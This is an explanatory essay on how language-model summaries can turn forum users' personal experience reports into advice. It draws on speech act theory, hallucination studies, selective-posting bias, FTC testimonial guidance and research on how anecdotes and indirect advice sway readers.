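# How language models turn personal accounts into advice when they summarize

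## Summaries, faithfulness and what a speaker does with words

People often write about what they have tried, on forums, in product reviews and in patient groups. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, condense this writing for readers who may never open the original. A summary can get every event right and still change what the writer was doing. Someone who writes that a remedy helped is describing their own experience, but a summary that reads "try this remedy" contains a recommendation the writer may never have made. Whether that is an error depends on what the writer was doing with the words, and philosophers of language have a vocabulary for describing this.

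### The magnesium thread

Take an invented forum thread as the standing example. A user asks, "How do you sleep better?", and three people answer. Comment A reads: "I took magnesium for two weeks and slept better. I'd also stopped drinking coffee." Comment B reads: "Did nothing for me." Comment C reads: "It upset my stomach. Ask a pharmacist first." A model could condense the thread in at least these ways (the summaries are invented too):

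| Kind of summary | Wording |
|---|---|
| Experience report | "One commenter slept better after two weeks of magnesium, having also given up coffee. One noticed no effect, and one got an upset stomach." |
| Reported advice | "One commenter recommends magnesium for sleep. Another recommends asking a pharmacist first." |
| Issued advice | "Take magnesium to sleep better." |

An experience report relays first-person testimony, a speaker's own account of what they did, felt or saw happen to them. Reported advice states that someone in the source recommends something. Issued advice recommends something directly to the reader, without attributing it to a commenter.

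The thread contains one explicit recommendation, C's advice about the pharmacist. Comment A describes two weeks and a result, so "one commenter recommends magnesium" is added advice, meaning advice in the summary that the source, read in context, does not give. A story told in answer to a question can be meant as a recommendation, but nothing in A's wording settles whether this one was. The experience report gets the events right but omits C's advice, which is a case of lost advice. The one-line instruction to take magnesium adds advice, loses C's advice, and also leaves out the coffee, the failure and the stomach ache.

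### Faithful and true

A language model writes a summary by continuing a text. It receives the source together with an instruction and then produces the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the source and the summary so far, and picks from the likely ones. The probability of a whole summary *w*₁ … *w*ₙ of a document *D* is the product of these steps:

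P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *D*) = ∏ P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁, *D*)

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined early systems in which the instruction could be as short as "TL;DR" after the document. Chatbot developers add training on the preferences of human raters, which makes answers that people like more probable. The model still chooses its output word by word, with no separate step for deciding whether a sentence should report or advise.

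The instruction may not settle it either. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from naming the requested action to leaving it implicit. Their coding scheme includes a category for raw text with no instruction. A person who pastes in only the magnesium thread might want to know what the commenters went through or what to do tonight.

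A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains words that the document does not support. The hallucination is intrinsic if the model distorts material from the document, and extrinsic if it adds something from outside. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which the article does not support. Another system's summary dated the election to 2016, which was correct but unfaithful because the article, as the model received it, never mentioned the year.

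Such cases turned out to be common enough to measure, though the rate depends on what is counted. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark each summary of 500 articles, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong. A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reported that about 30% of the entities in generated summaries were hallucinated and that more than half of those were factual. The figures do not contradict each other, because the first study counted stretches of text and the second counted entities. Both studies tested systems far weaker than those of 2026, so their figures are not a guide to current error rates, though the distinction between hallucination and factual error has held up better.

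Researchers already disagreed about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions that make a summary better, provided they are factual given the document and background knowledge. This is reasonable for a news story, where adding the year of an election helps the reader and doesn't attribute to anyone something they didn't say. It is harder to accept for the thread. Even if good trials one day show that magnesium improves sleep, "The commenters found that magnesium improves sleep" would still misdescribe what A, B and C wrote. The experience report would be faithful even if A had made the whole story up, because it agrees with what A wrote.

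"Take magnesium to sleep better" fits this scheme badly because an instruction is neither true nor false. The phrase does suggest that magnesium aids sleep, and a reader can check that claim against the document or the world. But a check for unsupported facts alone will miss the instruction itself. Many automatic scores mainly test facts, since they estimate entailment, meaning whether the summary must be true if the source is.

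### What a speaker does in saying something

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three kinds of act. The first is uttering a sentence with a certain meaning. The second, which he called illocutionary, is what the speaker does *in* uttering it, which may be advising, suggesting or ordering. The third is what the speaker brings about *by* uttering it, such as persuading or alarming the listener. A rough test for an illocutionary act is whether a speaker can perform it by naming it. A speaker can warn people by saying "I warn you that", but can't convince them by saying "I convince you that".

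The last distinction is important for personal accounts. Comment A may well lead a reader to buy magnesium, but that effect would not show that A advised anything. Someone who infers "A recommends magnesium" because A's story is encouraging confuses the comment's likely effect with what A did in writing it.

The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), wrote the structure of these acts as F(p). The content, *p*, is the state of affairs or action that the sentence is about. The force, F, is what the speaker does with that content, such as reporting it, advising it or asking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* gives the examples "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three have the same content, the door's being shut, which the speaker asks about, commands or asserts.

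A friend who knows your habits predicts, "You'll take magnesium tonight." Another friend advises, "Take magnesium tonight." Both sentences have the same content, that you take magnesium tonight, and differ only in force. Turning comment A into "take magnesium" also changes the content. According to Searle, the content of a directive is always that the hearer does some future action, while the content of A's comment is something A did in the past, so the person and the time change along with the force.

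Searle explained how forces differ with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in the cart. At the exit the two lists are the same. Suppose instead that the man bought pork chops instead of the bacon on his list, and the detective wrote "bacon". The detective can correct his list by changing "bacon" to "pork chops", but the husband can't fix his mistake by editing the shopping list. The detective has to make his words match the world, while the husband has to make the world match the words on his list. Searle called this difference direction of fit.

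An experience report is like the detective's list. If A took melatonin, then "took magnesium" is wrong and an editor should correct the summary. "Take magnesium" is closer to the shopping list, since it is meant to get the reader to do something, and it does not become false if the reader ignores it. Unlike the shopping list, though, advice leaves the choice with the person who receives it. In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) contrasts two things a parent might tell a teenager going to a party. "Be home by 10:30!" is an order, and the teenager can only plead with the parent to change it. "Don't drink more than two beers!" is advice here, and the teenager may fairly ask what would be so bad about a third. Advice can thus be poor without being false, if there is no good reason for it.

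Searle sorted illocutionary acts into five classes, of which three come up constantly in personal accounts. Assertives, which he called representatives, commit the speaker to something's being the case: "I slept better." Directives are attempts, gentle or fierce, to get the hearer to do something, and Searle put advising among them: "Ask a pharmacist first." Expressives voice a feeling about something that the speaker takes for granted. A fourth commenter who wrote "So grateful for magnesium!" would be doing that. The words presuppose that magnesium did the writer some good, and they have no direction of fit, because the writer is neither arguing that it did so nor asking anyone to take it. A summary that lists this person among those who "recommend magnesium" has replaced gratitude with advice. (The remaining classes are commissives, such as promises, and declarations, such as "You're fired".)

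Advising does not fit so neatly in its class. Searle noticed that one can advise people *to* leave but also advise them *that* the train will be late, which only tells them something relevant to their interests. Habgood-Coote argues that advising is not a single kind of speech act. On his account, it is a way of thinking through another person's problem with them, and it can be done with assertions, directives or questions alone. His examples for a gardener include "Water your seedlings after you plant them!", "Watering your seedlings helps them to root" and "If I were you, I'd water your seedlings." He cites a study of 280 online advice columns in which 52% of the advisory moves were declarative sentences and only 31% were imperatives inviting an action.

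This objection counts against searching for imperatives to find advice, but it is weaker against the distinction that matters for summaries. A financial adviser who lists facts about two funds has in one sense advised the client, but has not recommended either fund. C gave advice about the pharmacist in the narrower sense of recommending an action. Whether a sentence does that depends on context. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The ice is thin", which becomes a warning when said to children at the edge of a pond.

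### Reporting advice and giving it

A report of advice can look almost the same on the page as the advice itself. Austin found this difference in verbs such as "bet". Someone who says "I bet" under the right conditions makes a bet by saying it, while someone who says "he bets" only describes another person's bet. Similarly, "I recommend magnesium" is a recommendation, and "she recommends magnesium" is a report of one.

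Reported advice is therefore an assertive, even though its subject is a directive, so it can be true or false. "One commenter recommends asking a pharmacist" is true of the thread, but "One commenter recommends magnesium" is false on the plain reading of A. If the summary includes "Ask a pharmacist before taking magnesium" without attributing it to a commenter, the model hasn't added the advice, since C gave it, but the reader can't tell that it came from one stranger with a sore stomach.

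We can judge whether a summary issues advice without settling whether language models perform speech acts. That question is open, and one might argue that a model has no intentions and so cannot perform any, including advising. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) lists arguments that language models cannot genuinely perform speech acts, along with a narrower view that they may manage some, namely assertions. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and can be true or false, even if we don't assume that the system has a mind or means anything by them. "Issued advice" can likewise describe the sentence, because it has the form and context of a recommendation and a reader will ordinarily take it as one.

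Stone and Stojnić also show why the ordinary meaning of words can cause trouble. They discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT called a writer's essay "a stunning piece" although the system had not retrieved the text. A word like "stunning" normally expresses a judgment the speaker formed by reading. "Magnesium works wonders" has a similar defect in a summary, because the phrase would be based on the commenter's own sleep in a comment but is based on no one's experience once the summary leaves the commenter out.

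### Who vouches, and how firmly

To judge how far to rely on a claim, a reader needs to know its epistemic status as well as its force. Epistemic status covers who vouches for the claim, on what basis and how firmly. A reports sleeping better, based on two weeks of experience, and does not hedge. Hedges are words or phrases that weaken a commitment, such as "may" or "in my case". A does not say that magnesium was the cause, and the remark about coffee gives the reader a reason to wonder whether it was.

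Assertives differ in status, and this affects which replies make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an assertion but not to a conjecture, and that to testify is to assert something as a witness. If someone asks A how they know they slept better, A can cite their own experience. That experience alone is a much weaker answer if the question is how they know that "Magnesium improves sleep."

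Information about how a speaker knows something is easy to lose in English. Many languages require speakers to mark grammatically whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from others. Linguists call this marking evidentiality, and *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) treats it as a framework for examining whether language models distinguish witnessed, inferred and reported information. In English the marking is optional and takes extra words, which is why it "compresses away", according to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026). A model that shortens a text can delete an optional phrase and still leave a grammatical sentence.

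Identifying the source is only part of the remedy. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle first-hand and relayed claims, distinguishes marking a claim's source from having grounds to assert the claim. "One commenter found that magnesium improves sleep" marks its source, but it also presents a general fact as that person's finding, based on two weeks without coffee.

Firmness varies independently of force, which is easy to miss because "force" sounds like a matter of strength. Searle warned against picturing a single scale. Suggesting a trip to the movies and insisting on one are both directives, one weak and one strong. "I guess Bill stole the money" and "I solemnly swear that Bill stole the money" are likewise weak and strong assertives. So "You might try magnesium" is hedged advice, while "Magnesium cured me" is a confident report. An editor who softens "Take magnesium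 to sleep better" to "Magnesium may be worth a try" makes the summary more cautious, but it still contains a recommendation that A never made.

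## What must be added to an experience before it supports advice

An argument from comment A to "You should take magnesium" needs at least these premises:

1. Magnesium caused A's improvement.
2. Magnesium helps other people too.
3. The reader resembles the people it helps, in the respects that matter.
4. The reader wants to sleep better.
5. Magnesium beats the alternatives once the reader counts cost and risk.

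A states none of these five assumptions. Some may be true, and a reader may learn them elsewhere, but anyone who draws the advice from A's story alone is assuming all five.

### What could supply each premise

A knows that better sleep followed the magnesium but can't know how the same two weeks would have gone without it. The coffee is an obvious rival explanation. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, mention two more that apply even to people who change nothing else, the placebo effect and regression to the mean. Regression to the mean matters here because people tend to try remedies when they are sleeping at their worst, and their sleep usually returns closer to normal whatever they take. A randomized trial deals with all of these by randomly assigning people to magnesium or a dummy pill and comparing the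 groups. A could run a small version at home, with a friend switching between real and dummy pills in unlabeled bottles for a few months. One person's account can therefore support a causal claim about that person, but only if it is much more careful than A's.

If A did all this and the magnesium really helped, we would know that magnesium can help someone, but not what share of people it helps. We can't learn that from B, who noticed nothing, because even a remedy that works for half its users doesn't work for the other half. A large trial or records of everyone who tried magnesium could supply the share.

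A rate for a group doesn't show whether this reader is like the people in it. A reader kept awake by a newborn may have a different problem from A's. *Assessment of Web-Based Consumer Reviews as a Resource for Drug Performance*, a 2015 study of drug reviews, points out that most review sites don't require the dose, the length of treatment, other drugs taken or the severity of the illness. A gives the length of treatment and mentions the coffee, but leaves out the dose and the original problem.

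Only the reader can say whether they want to sleep better. The person who asked "How do you sleep better?" obviously does, so the thread supplies this premise for them, but not for someone who has a chatbot summarize the thread out of curiosity.

Comparing an option with its alternatives requires facts about each one and a judgment of how much each drawback matters. In *Communicating the Costs and Benefits of Medical Interventions*, the physician Peter Ubel asks his audience to imagine having angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Bypass surgery offers a 75% chance of cure but is a major operation. Balloon angioplasty, which widens the artery from inside, offers a 50% chance, and the patient leaves the hospital in two days. Two patients can accept these figures and still reasonably choose differently. A's comment lacks even the facts needed for a comparison, because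 A never tried giving up coffee alone, which costs nothing and would not have upset C's stomach.

Nobody is better placed than the speaker to know how they felt, but that doesn't make them certain how anyone else would feel. Suppose a fourth commenter writes, "I stopped wearing my sleep tracker and felt so relieved." The commenter can hardly be wrong about the relief. But the advice "Stop wearing your sleep tracker" depends on a prediction that the reader would feel relieved too, and a reader who enjoys the graphs would not. Even if the reader would feel relieved, the relief may not be worth losing the data, which a doctor may have asked for.

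### "Is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume raised a well-known worry about this kind of argument. He complained that moral writers move, without saying so, from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought", a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading takes this as the logical rule that purely factual premises cannot entail an evaluative conclusion. Other interpreters think Hume meant only that people could not have discovered virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. On their reading, someone who already has moral concepts may infer moral conclusions from facts.

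If the stricter reading is right, no number of comments entails that anyone should take magnesium. But this explains only part of the trouble with summaries, because A's comment also doesn't establish the factual premises about cause, other people and resemblance. For example, "Magnesium improves sleep" contains no "ought" but still goes beyond what A wrote.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" appears only when the reader's wants are considered, and it is fairly easy to bridge for everyday advice. If a reader wants to sleep better and magnesium is the best way to do it, "you should take magnesium" follows once we add that people have reason to take the best means to their ends. Few people who want to sleep better would object to that principle, though interpreters disagree about whether Hume would have accepted even that.

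In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, Searle (1964) tried to show that one can cross the gap without appealing to anybody's wants. He imagines that Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." If conditions are normal (both speak English, and Jones isn't joking or acting in a play), Jones has made a promise. Promising is by definition taking on an obligation, so Jones has taken one on. Other things being equal, he is then under that obligation, and people ought to do what they are obliged to do. So Jones ought to pay, whether or not paying gets him anything he wants. Searle maintains that the added premises are only tautologies and facts about English and the situation.

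Critics have looked for a hidden value judgment in Searle's argument, such as the seemingly moral principle that one ought to keep one's promises. Searle replies that this principle is true by definition, because calling something a promise already grants that, other things being equal, the speaker should keep it. Sikora (1975) accepts that a promise brings at least a provisional obligation, but denies that purely factual grounds can establish that someone has promised. Searle also considers an anthropologist who goes through the same steps without endorsing any of them, and concludes only that "according to them" Jones ought to pay. Searle answers that this detached reading does not make the ordinary one invalid. The anthropologist's conclusion differs from Searle's much as reporting advice differs from giving it.

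Even if Searle is right, his derivation does not lead from A's comment to "take magnesium". It works because Jones made a promise by speaking, and that promise obliges Jones himself. If A had written "I recommend magnesium", the parallel first step would lead to "A recommended magnesium", which is reported advice. The derivation could not then reach "the reader ought to take it", because a recommendation does not oblige the person who hears it.

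### Many accounts instead of one

A long thread may contain hundreds of accounts, and more accounts would help if people posted regardless of how things went. Suppose 1,000 people try a remedy that has no effect, and 300 of them improve anyway. Of those who improve, 20% post about it, compared with 2% of the others.

| | Tried the remedy | Posted about it |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 300 | 60 |
| Did not improve | 700 | 14 |
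| Total | 1,000 | 74 |
| Share who improved | 30% | 81% |

"Of 74 commenters, 60 improved" is a faithful summary, but it is misleading as grounds for advice. It suggests that most people who try the remedy get better, when 30% do, and that the remedy is the reason, when the 300 who got better would have improved without it.

The posts also make it hard to tell a useless remedy from a good one. Suppose another remedy raises the number who improve from 300 to 500, and people post at the same rates. It would get 100 favorable posts and 10 unfavorable ones, or 91% favorable, compared with 81% for the remedy that does nothing. A reader who knew the two posting rates could calculate how many people improved, but a thread doesn't contain those rates, and a model can't recover them by counting posts.

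Something like this seems to happen with real products. De Barra and colleagues compared the weight losses in 1,359 Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with those in clinical trials. At about six months, 93% of reviewers (64 of 69) reported losing 10 kg or more, while 27% of participants in one trial (19 of 71) had lost that much. The researchers also looked at herbal and vitamin fertility products with no good evidence behind them. Among reviewers who had used one for about a month, 53% (100 of 190) reported a pregnancy. In a German study of couples trying to conceive, 38% of women (129 of 340) became pregnant in the first cycle, even though that study had excluded couples with fertility problems and many of the reviewers had been trying for a long time.

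Nobody observed the dieters who stayed silent, so the evidence for selective posting is indirect. Fake reviews could produce the same pattern, but the researchers would expect those to cause bursts of inflated claims, and they instead found a similar distortion in all ten periods they checked between 1996 and 2012. Some of the gap may also come from who sticks with a diet for six months, which is another selection effect. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Don't believe the hype!*, de Barra later found that the average fall in cholesterol with Benecol was more than three times as large in Amazon reviews as in trials.

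One might hope that the better remedy would at least keep the better reputation, if selective posting flatters all of them. De Barra and colleagues proved that it need not. Let *d*(*x*) be the distribution of outcomes among users and *f*(*x*) the chance that someone with outcome *x* reports it, which rises as outcomes improve. The average outcome that a newcomer hears about is then

∫ *x* *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*

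For any treatment, some such *f* makes a strictly worse treatment look better. In a simplified case, half the users of a useless remedy score 0 out of 10 afterward, half score 10, and everyone posts except those who score 0. The average score in the posts is 10. A better remedy raises the bottom half from 0 to 5. Those people now post too, so the average falls to 7.5.

### What a testimonial implies in an advertisement

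The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, interprets a consumer's testimonial about a product's performance as a claim that the product works (*Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, 2023). The advertiser needs the same evidence as if it had made the claim directly, and testimonials do not count as scientific evidence. According to the FTC, people will also likely take an advertised customer's experience of a key feature as representative of what buyers generally achieve. An advertiser who can't support that should clearly disclose what buyers can generally expect.

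In one of the FTC's examples, three customers say that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, although fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. Adding "Results not typical" does not fix the ad. The FTC tested that disclaimer on other ads, along with a stronger one that said readers were unlikely to get similar results. Neither did enough to remove the impression that the results were representative. Stating the average saving would work better, but an average from homes in a warm climate can still mislead if the ad also runs in a cold one.

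These examples suggest that adding a disclaimer after "Take magnesium" may do little, and a thread provides no average result to report instead. Detail seems to work better. The FTC describes a dieter who lost 110 pounds on shakes, raw vegetables and six hours of vigorous exercise a day. An ad that states all of this is unlikely to make ordinary buyers expect the same result, but one that shortens it to "diet and exercise" does not warn them adequately. A summary that reduced A's remark about coffee to "along with other changes" would have a similar fault.

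Under the FTC's Guides, three people who praise a film outside a theater don't imply that most viewers will like it, because the audience understands that these are personal opinions. But a paid influencer whose eczema clears up may be liable for announcing that a lotion "cures eczema" and that all followers with eczema should use it, because those claims go beyond personal experience without a reasonable basis. The Guides cover advertising, so they don't apply to an ordinary customer's unpaid post or, presumably, to a neutral summary of a forum. People probably still read testimonials in some of the same ways, though, when nobody is selling anything.

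### How stories sway choices

Stories can influence people even when better evidence is on the same page. Researchers asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia to choose between bypass surgery, with a 75% cure rate, and angioplasty, with a 50% cure rate. Everyone also read invented patient testimonials describing one success and one failure with angioplasty. For bypass surgery, some read about three successes and one failure, matching its cure rate, and 44% of them chose the surgery. Others read about one success and one failure, and only 30% of them chose it, although the statistics were the same.

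In a second study, everyone read two success stories and two failure stories about angioplasty. This time the mix of bypass stories made no clear difference, with 37% choosing surgery when the stories matched its cure rate and 34% when they did not. Among people who read no stories, only the statistics, 58% chose surgery, so matching the stories to the cure rate did not lead to the same choices as the statistics alone. The people who read stories weren't necessarily mistaken, since a story about an operation may help people understand something that a percentage doesn't.

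Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, tested whether a patient's story affects people's judgments when it adds no information to the statistics. Participants read about a fictitious trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some then read about Jamie, a patient in that trial whose headaches persisted. Jamie had no side effects, and the 12.7% failure rate already included her. These participants still rated the injections as less effective and were less willing to try them. Adding a story about a patient who got better did not reliably undo this effect.

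In a larger experiment with 1,539 people, Line and colleagues also showed some participants a picture of 100 figures, colored by outcome, with one figure circled as Jamie. The picture improved people's opinion of the treatment overall but did not reduce the effect of her story. Negative accounts, mostly from online discussions, also swayed people who had read standard patient leaflets about real procedures such as epidurals. But a success story made no difference when added to the statistics, though on its own it persuaded people about as much as the trial result did.

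Personal stories don't always persuade people. In a survey about knee replacement with 1,616 middle-aged and older Americans, two testimonials that agreed strongly affected what people recommended, but a single testimonial had no significant effect. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat or their own health, while statistics persuade more when people have less at stake. The tone of a story may matter more than its facts. When de Barra and colleagues asked people to choose between two diets, enthusiastic reviews attracted them, but larger reported weight losses without the extra enthusiasm did not.

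These experiments show that a faithful report can itself sway readers, but none compared an experience report with a summary that issues advice, so they don't show how much harm the added advice does. Designers of patient decision aids, the leaflets and tools that help people choose a treatment, have had to decide whether to include stories. Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?*, concluded that stories may help in some situations but that the evidence does not support requiring them.

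### When an account is enough to act on

This standard may seem too high, because ignoring personal accounts until a trial appears would discard evidence. People often get good answers when they ask strangers which café near the station is quiet enough to work in, though nobody runs trials on such questions. Personal accounts can also reveal an effect before researchers confirm it. After the Covid-19 vaccines came out, people reported changes in their menstrual cycles, and later studies found the same changes, as Line and colleagues note. Consumer reviews cover a wider range of patients and conditions than a tightly controlled trial does.

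This is a good reply. Trying something is worthwhile if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that it helps, *b* is what the help would be worth and *c* is the cost of trying, including the risks. If a month of magnesium costs a reader $10 in total, and better sleep would be worth $200, any chance above 5% is enough. Even with the coffee, A's comment might reasonably persuade someone that the chance is that high, and a reader who sleeps no better can stop. If trying the remedy meant giving up a prescribed drug, *c* could be so large that no forum thread would justify it.

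The reply therefore justifies a reader's decision to try magnesium after reading the thread, but it does much less to justify a model replacing the thread with "Take magnesium to sleep better." The values of *b* and *c* depend on the reader's own life, and to estimate *p* the reader needs to know that A also gave up coffee, that B noticed nothing and that the accounts come from three strangers. An experience report can include those details in two sentences.

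## When a personal story is already meant as advice

People often give advice by telling a story. If a friend asks, "What should I do about my sleep?" and you answer, "I took magnesium and slept better," you are suggesting magnesium. So changing "I did this" to "they suggest this" in a summary is not always an error. Here the change would be accurate, because reporting only that you took magnesium would leave out why you mentioned it.

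A Reddit post was titled "Parenting with a history of depression?", and one reply began, "I took my meds the whole time." The person replying also mentioned using tools from therapy and talking to other people on Reddit. Govindarajan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice*, read this reply as advice, although it contains no "should" and no imperative. They add that the same story could merely support a piece of advice if the question were different.

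### How the question changes what a story does

Searle called this an indirect speech act, in which a speaker performs one kind of act by performing another. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question, but at dinner it is a request. Statements can work the same way. In one scene from the Korean test by Koo and colleagues, a wife getting ready to go out asks her husband about the weather, and his answer, "It's nice outside," gives her information. In another, the husband has been lying on the couch all day, and the wife says "It's nice outside" to suggest that he get up.

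The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by the assumption that people in a conversation are cooperating. Suppose someone asks for things to try and gets a story about magnesium. The story wouldn't answer the request if it were only autobiography. If the writer is trying to help, they are probably suggesting magnesium.

The force of comment A, about two weeks of magnesium without coffee, likewise depends on the question above it.

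| Question | What A is most likely doing | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| "What should I try?" | Suggesting magnesium | "One commenter suggested magnesium. They had slept better after two weeks on it, but had also given up coffee." |
| "What happened to you?" | Reporting | "One commenter slept better after two weeks of magnesium, having also given up coffee." |
| "Does magnesium have side effects?" | Reporting, perhaps reassuring | "One commenter took magnesium for two weeks and mentioned no side effects." |

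A's comment is a story, so it fully answers "What happened to you?" and the reader has no reason to look for a further point. It doesn't directly answer "Does magnesium have side effects?", because A never mentions any. A reader may infer that A noticed none, since someone with a bad stomach would probably have said so, but that doesn't imply that A recommends magnesium.

Even when the comment answers "What should I try?", the remark about coffee could be a second suggestion or a warning not to give magnesium all the credit. Not every reply to a request for advice is advice, either. B's "Did nothing for me" might be a hint not to bother, or B might just be adding a result. Lindholm (2017), in *So now I'm panic attack free!*, found that people on a pregnancy and parenting forum replied with stories to give advice, but also to build rapport, back up advice, agree or disagree, and suggest what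 was causing someone's health problem. A parent who replies, "Mine woke every hour until he was two," may only be trying to show the other parent that they aren't alone.

### How much of an advice thread is advice

Govindarajan and colleagues collected 18,456 sentences from replies to 684 posts in two Reddit forums. r/AskParents is for questions about raising children, while r/needadvice covers any topic and has stricter moderators. Paid annotators saw each post with its replies and highlighted whatever they considered advice on the question, whether direct or indirect. Five people annotated each batch, and an algorithm combined their answers, giving more weight to those who seemed more reliable.

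About 29% of the sentences in r/AskParents and 37% in r/needadvice counted as advice. In the rest, people wished the asker luck, thought aloud about the situation or gave reasons for a suggestion. For example, someone asked whether 12 was too late to start a hobby, and one reply suggested woodworking. The next sentence, that woodworking is fun and frustrating "in a good way", supports the suggestion but is not itself advice. A model that treated every sentence in these forums as advice would be wrong about most of them.

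The researchers then checked 213 of the advice sentences by hand to see how many were personal narrative. They found 22 of 134 (16.4%) in r/AskParents and 5 of 79 (6.33%) in r/needadvice. The sample came from only 13 posts, so the percentages are rough. They also measure how often advice takes the form of a story. To judge a summary, we would need to know how often a story is advice, which we can't calculate from these figures.

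People who know what to look for still disagree about which sentences advise. Three of the researchers, two of them trained linguists, labeled 313 sentences themselves. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often two people agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.529 for r/AskParents and 0.572 for r/needadvice, which the researchers call moderate. To see what that means, imagine two annotators who each mark 30% of sentences as advice. They would agree on 58% of sentences by chance, so a kappa of about 0.52 means that they agree on 80% and disagree on one sentence in five. The researchers then settled their differences, and the combined labels from the paid annotators matched the settled ones somewhat better, with kappas of 0.669 and 0.681.

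SemEval-2019 Task 9, a public competition in detecting suggestions, avoided much of this difficulty by leaving context out. Its organizers took sentences from a software forum and hotel reviews, and counted a sentence as a suggestion only if a reader could recognize it as one on its own. By that standard, "I took my meds the whole time" is never a suggestion, whatever question it answers. The standard is sensible for finding explicit recommendations, but using it to count added advice would mean marking a summary wrong for correctly reporting an indirect suggestion.

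Even explicit wording is an unreliable sign of advice. The competition's baseline program searched for words such as "suggest" and "recommend" and grammatical patterns such as modal verbs. When Govindarajan and colleagues ran it on r/AskParents, it found 70% of the advice, but only about a third of the sentences it flagged were advice.

### Whether models recognize indirect advice

Govindarajan and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to pick out the advice. They scored it out of 100 with F1, which combines the share of the advice that a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. BERT scored 51.9 on r/AskParents and 77.8 on r/needadvice. Its scores fell to 32.2 and 45.9 on sentences containing "me", "my" or "we", which the researchers used as a rough sign of personal narrative. For example, it missed the depressed parent's remark about talking to others on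 Reddit.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy of showing the model the question, which people rely on to recognize indirect advice, but BERT's score on r/needadvice fell to 72.5. They suspect that joining text by two different writers caused the drop. BERT is far weaker than the chatbots that now summarize threads, so this result is out of date, but it does show that a model can have the context and fail to use it.

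The 12 models that Koo and colleagues tested, which date from 2024, also had the most trouble with statements meant to get someone to act. The best of them, Claude 3 Opus, identified the intention in 63% of such cases, compared with 72% for people. Plain descriptions of fact were harder than opinions. In one item, a staff member tells people waiting outside a restaurant, "It's sold out." The researchers intended this as a suggestion to eat elsewhere, but all 52 human participants and all 12 models took it as information, so the answer key may be wrong on this item.

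A model can miss a hint or read one into a plain statement. In this test, GPT-4 got 85% of the plain statements right but only 58% of the indirect acts, so it tended to miss what people were hinting at. A model with that tendency would leave advice out of its summaries. Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on indirect acts (75%) than on plain statements (69%).

A newer test found models reading too much into people's words. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) asked 12 models to choose among five possible meanings of a question, given the situation in which someone asked it. In one item, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People heard an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 hard items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human consensus 67% of the time, while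 individual people averaged 88%.

A model with this habit might well turn a story into a recommendation. But Arai and Ren tested questions rather than stories, and they chose the 400 items partly because models or people had disagreed about them. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The results therefore suggest how current models could add advice to a story, but they don't show how often this happens.

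### Why people answer with stories

One reason people give advice through personal stories is that "You should do X" makes the speaker sound like an expert. Kouper (2010), in *The Pragmatics of Peer Advice in a LiveJournal Community*, studied an online community of mothers who often exchanged advice. According to Sillence (2013), in *Giving and Receiving Peer Advice in an Online Breast Cancer Support Group*, Kouper found that members avoided sounding like experts by putting their advice into accounts of their own experience.

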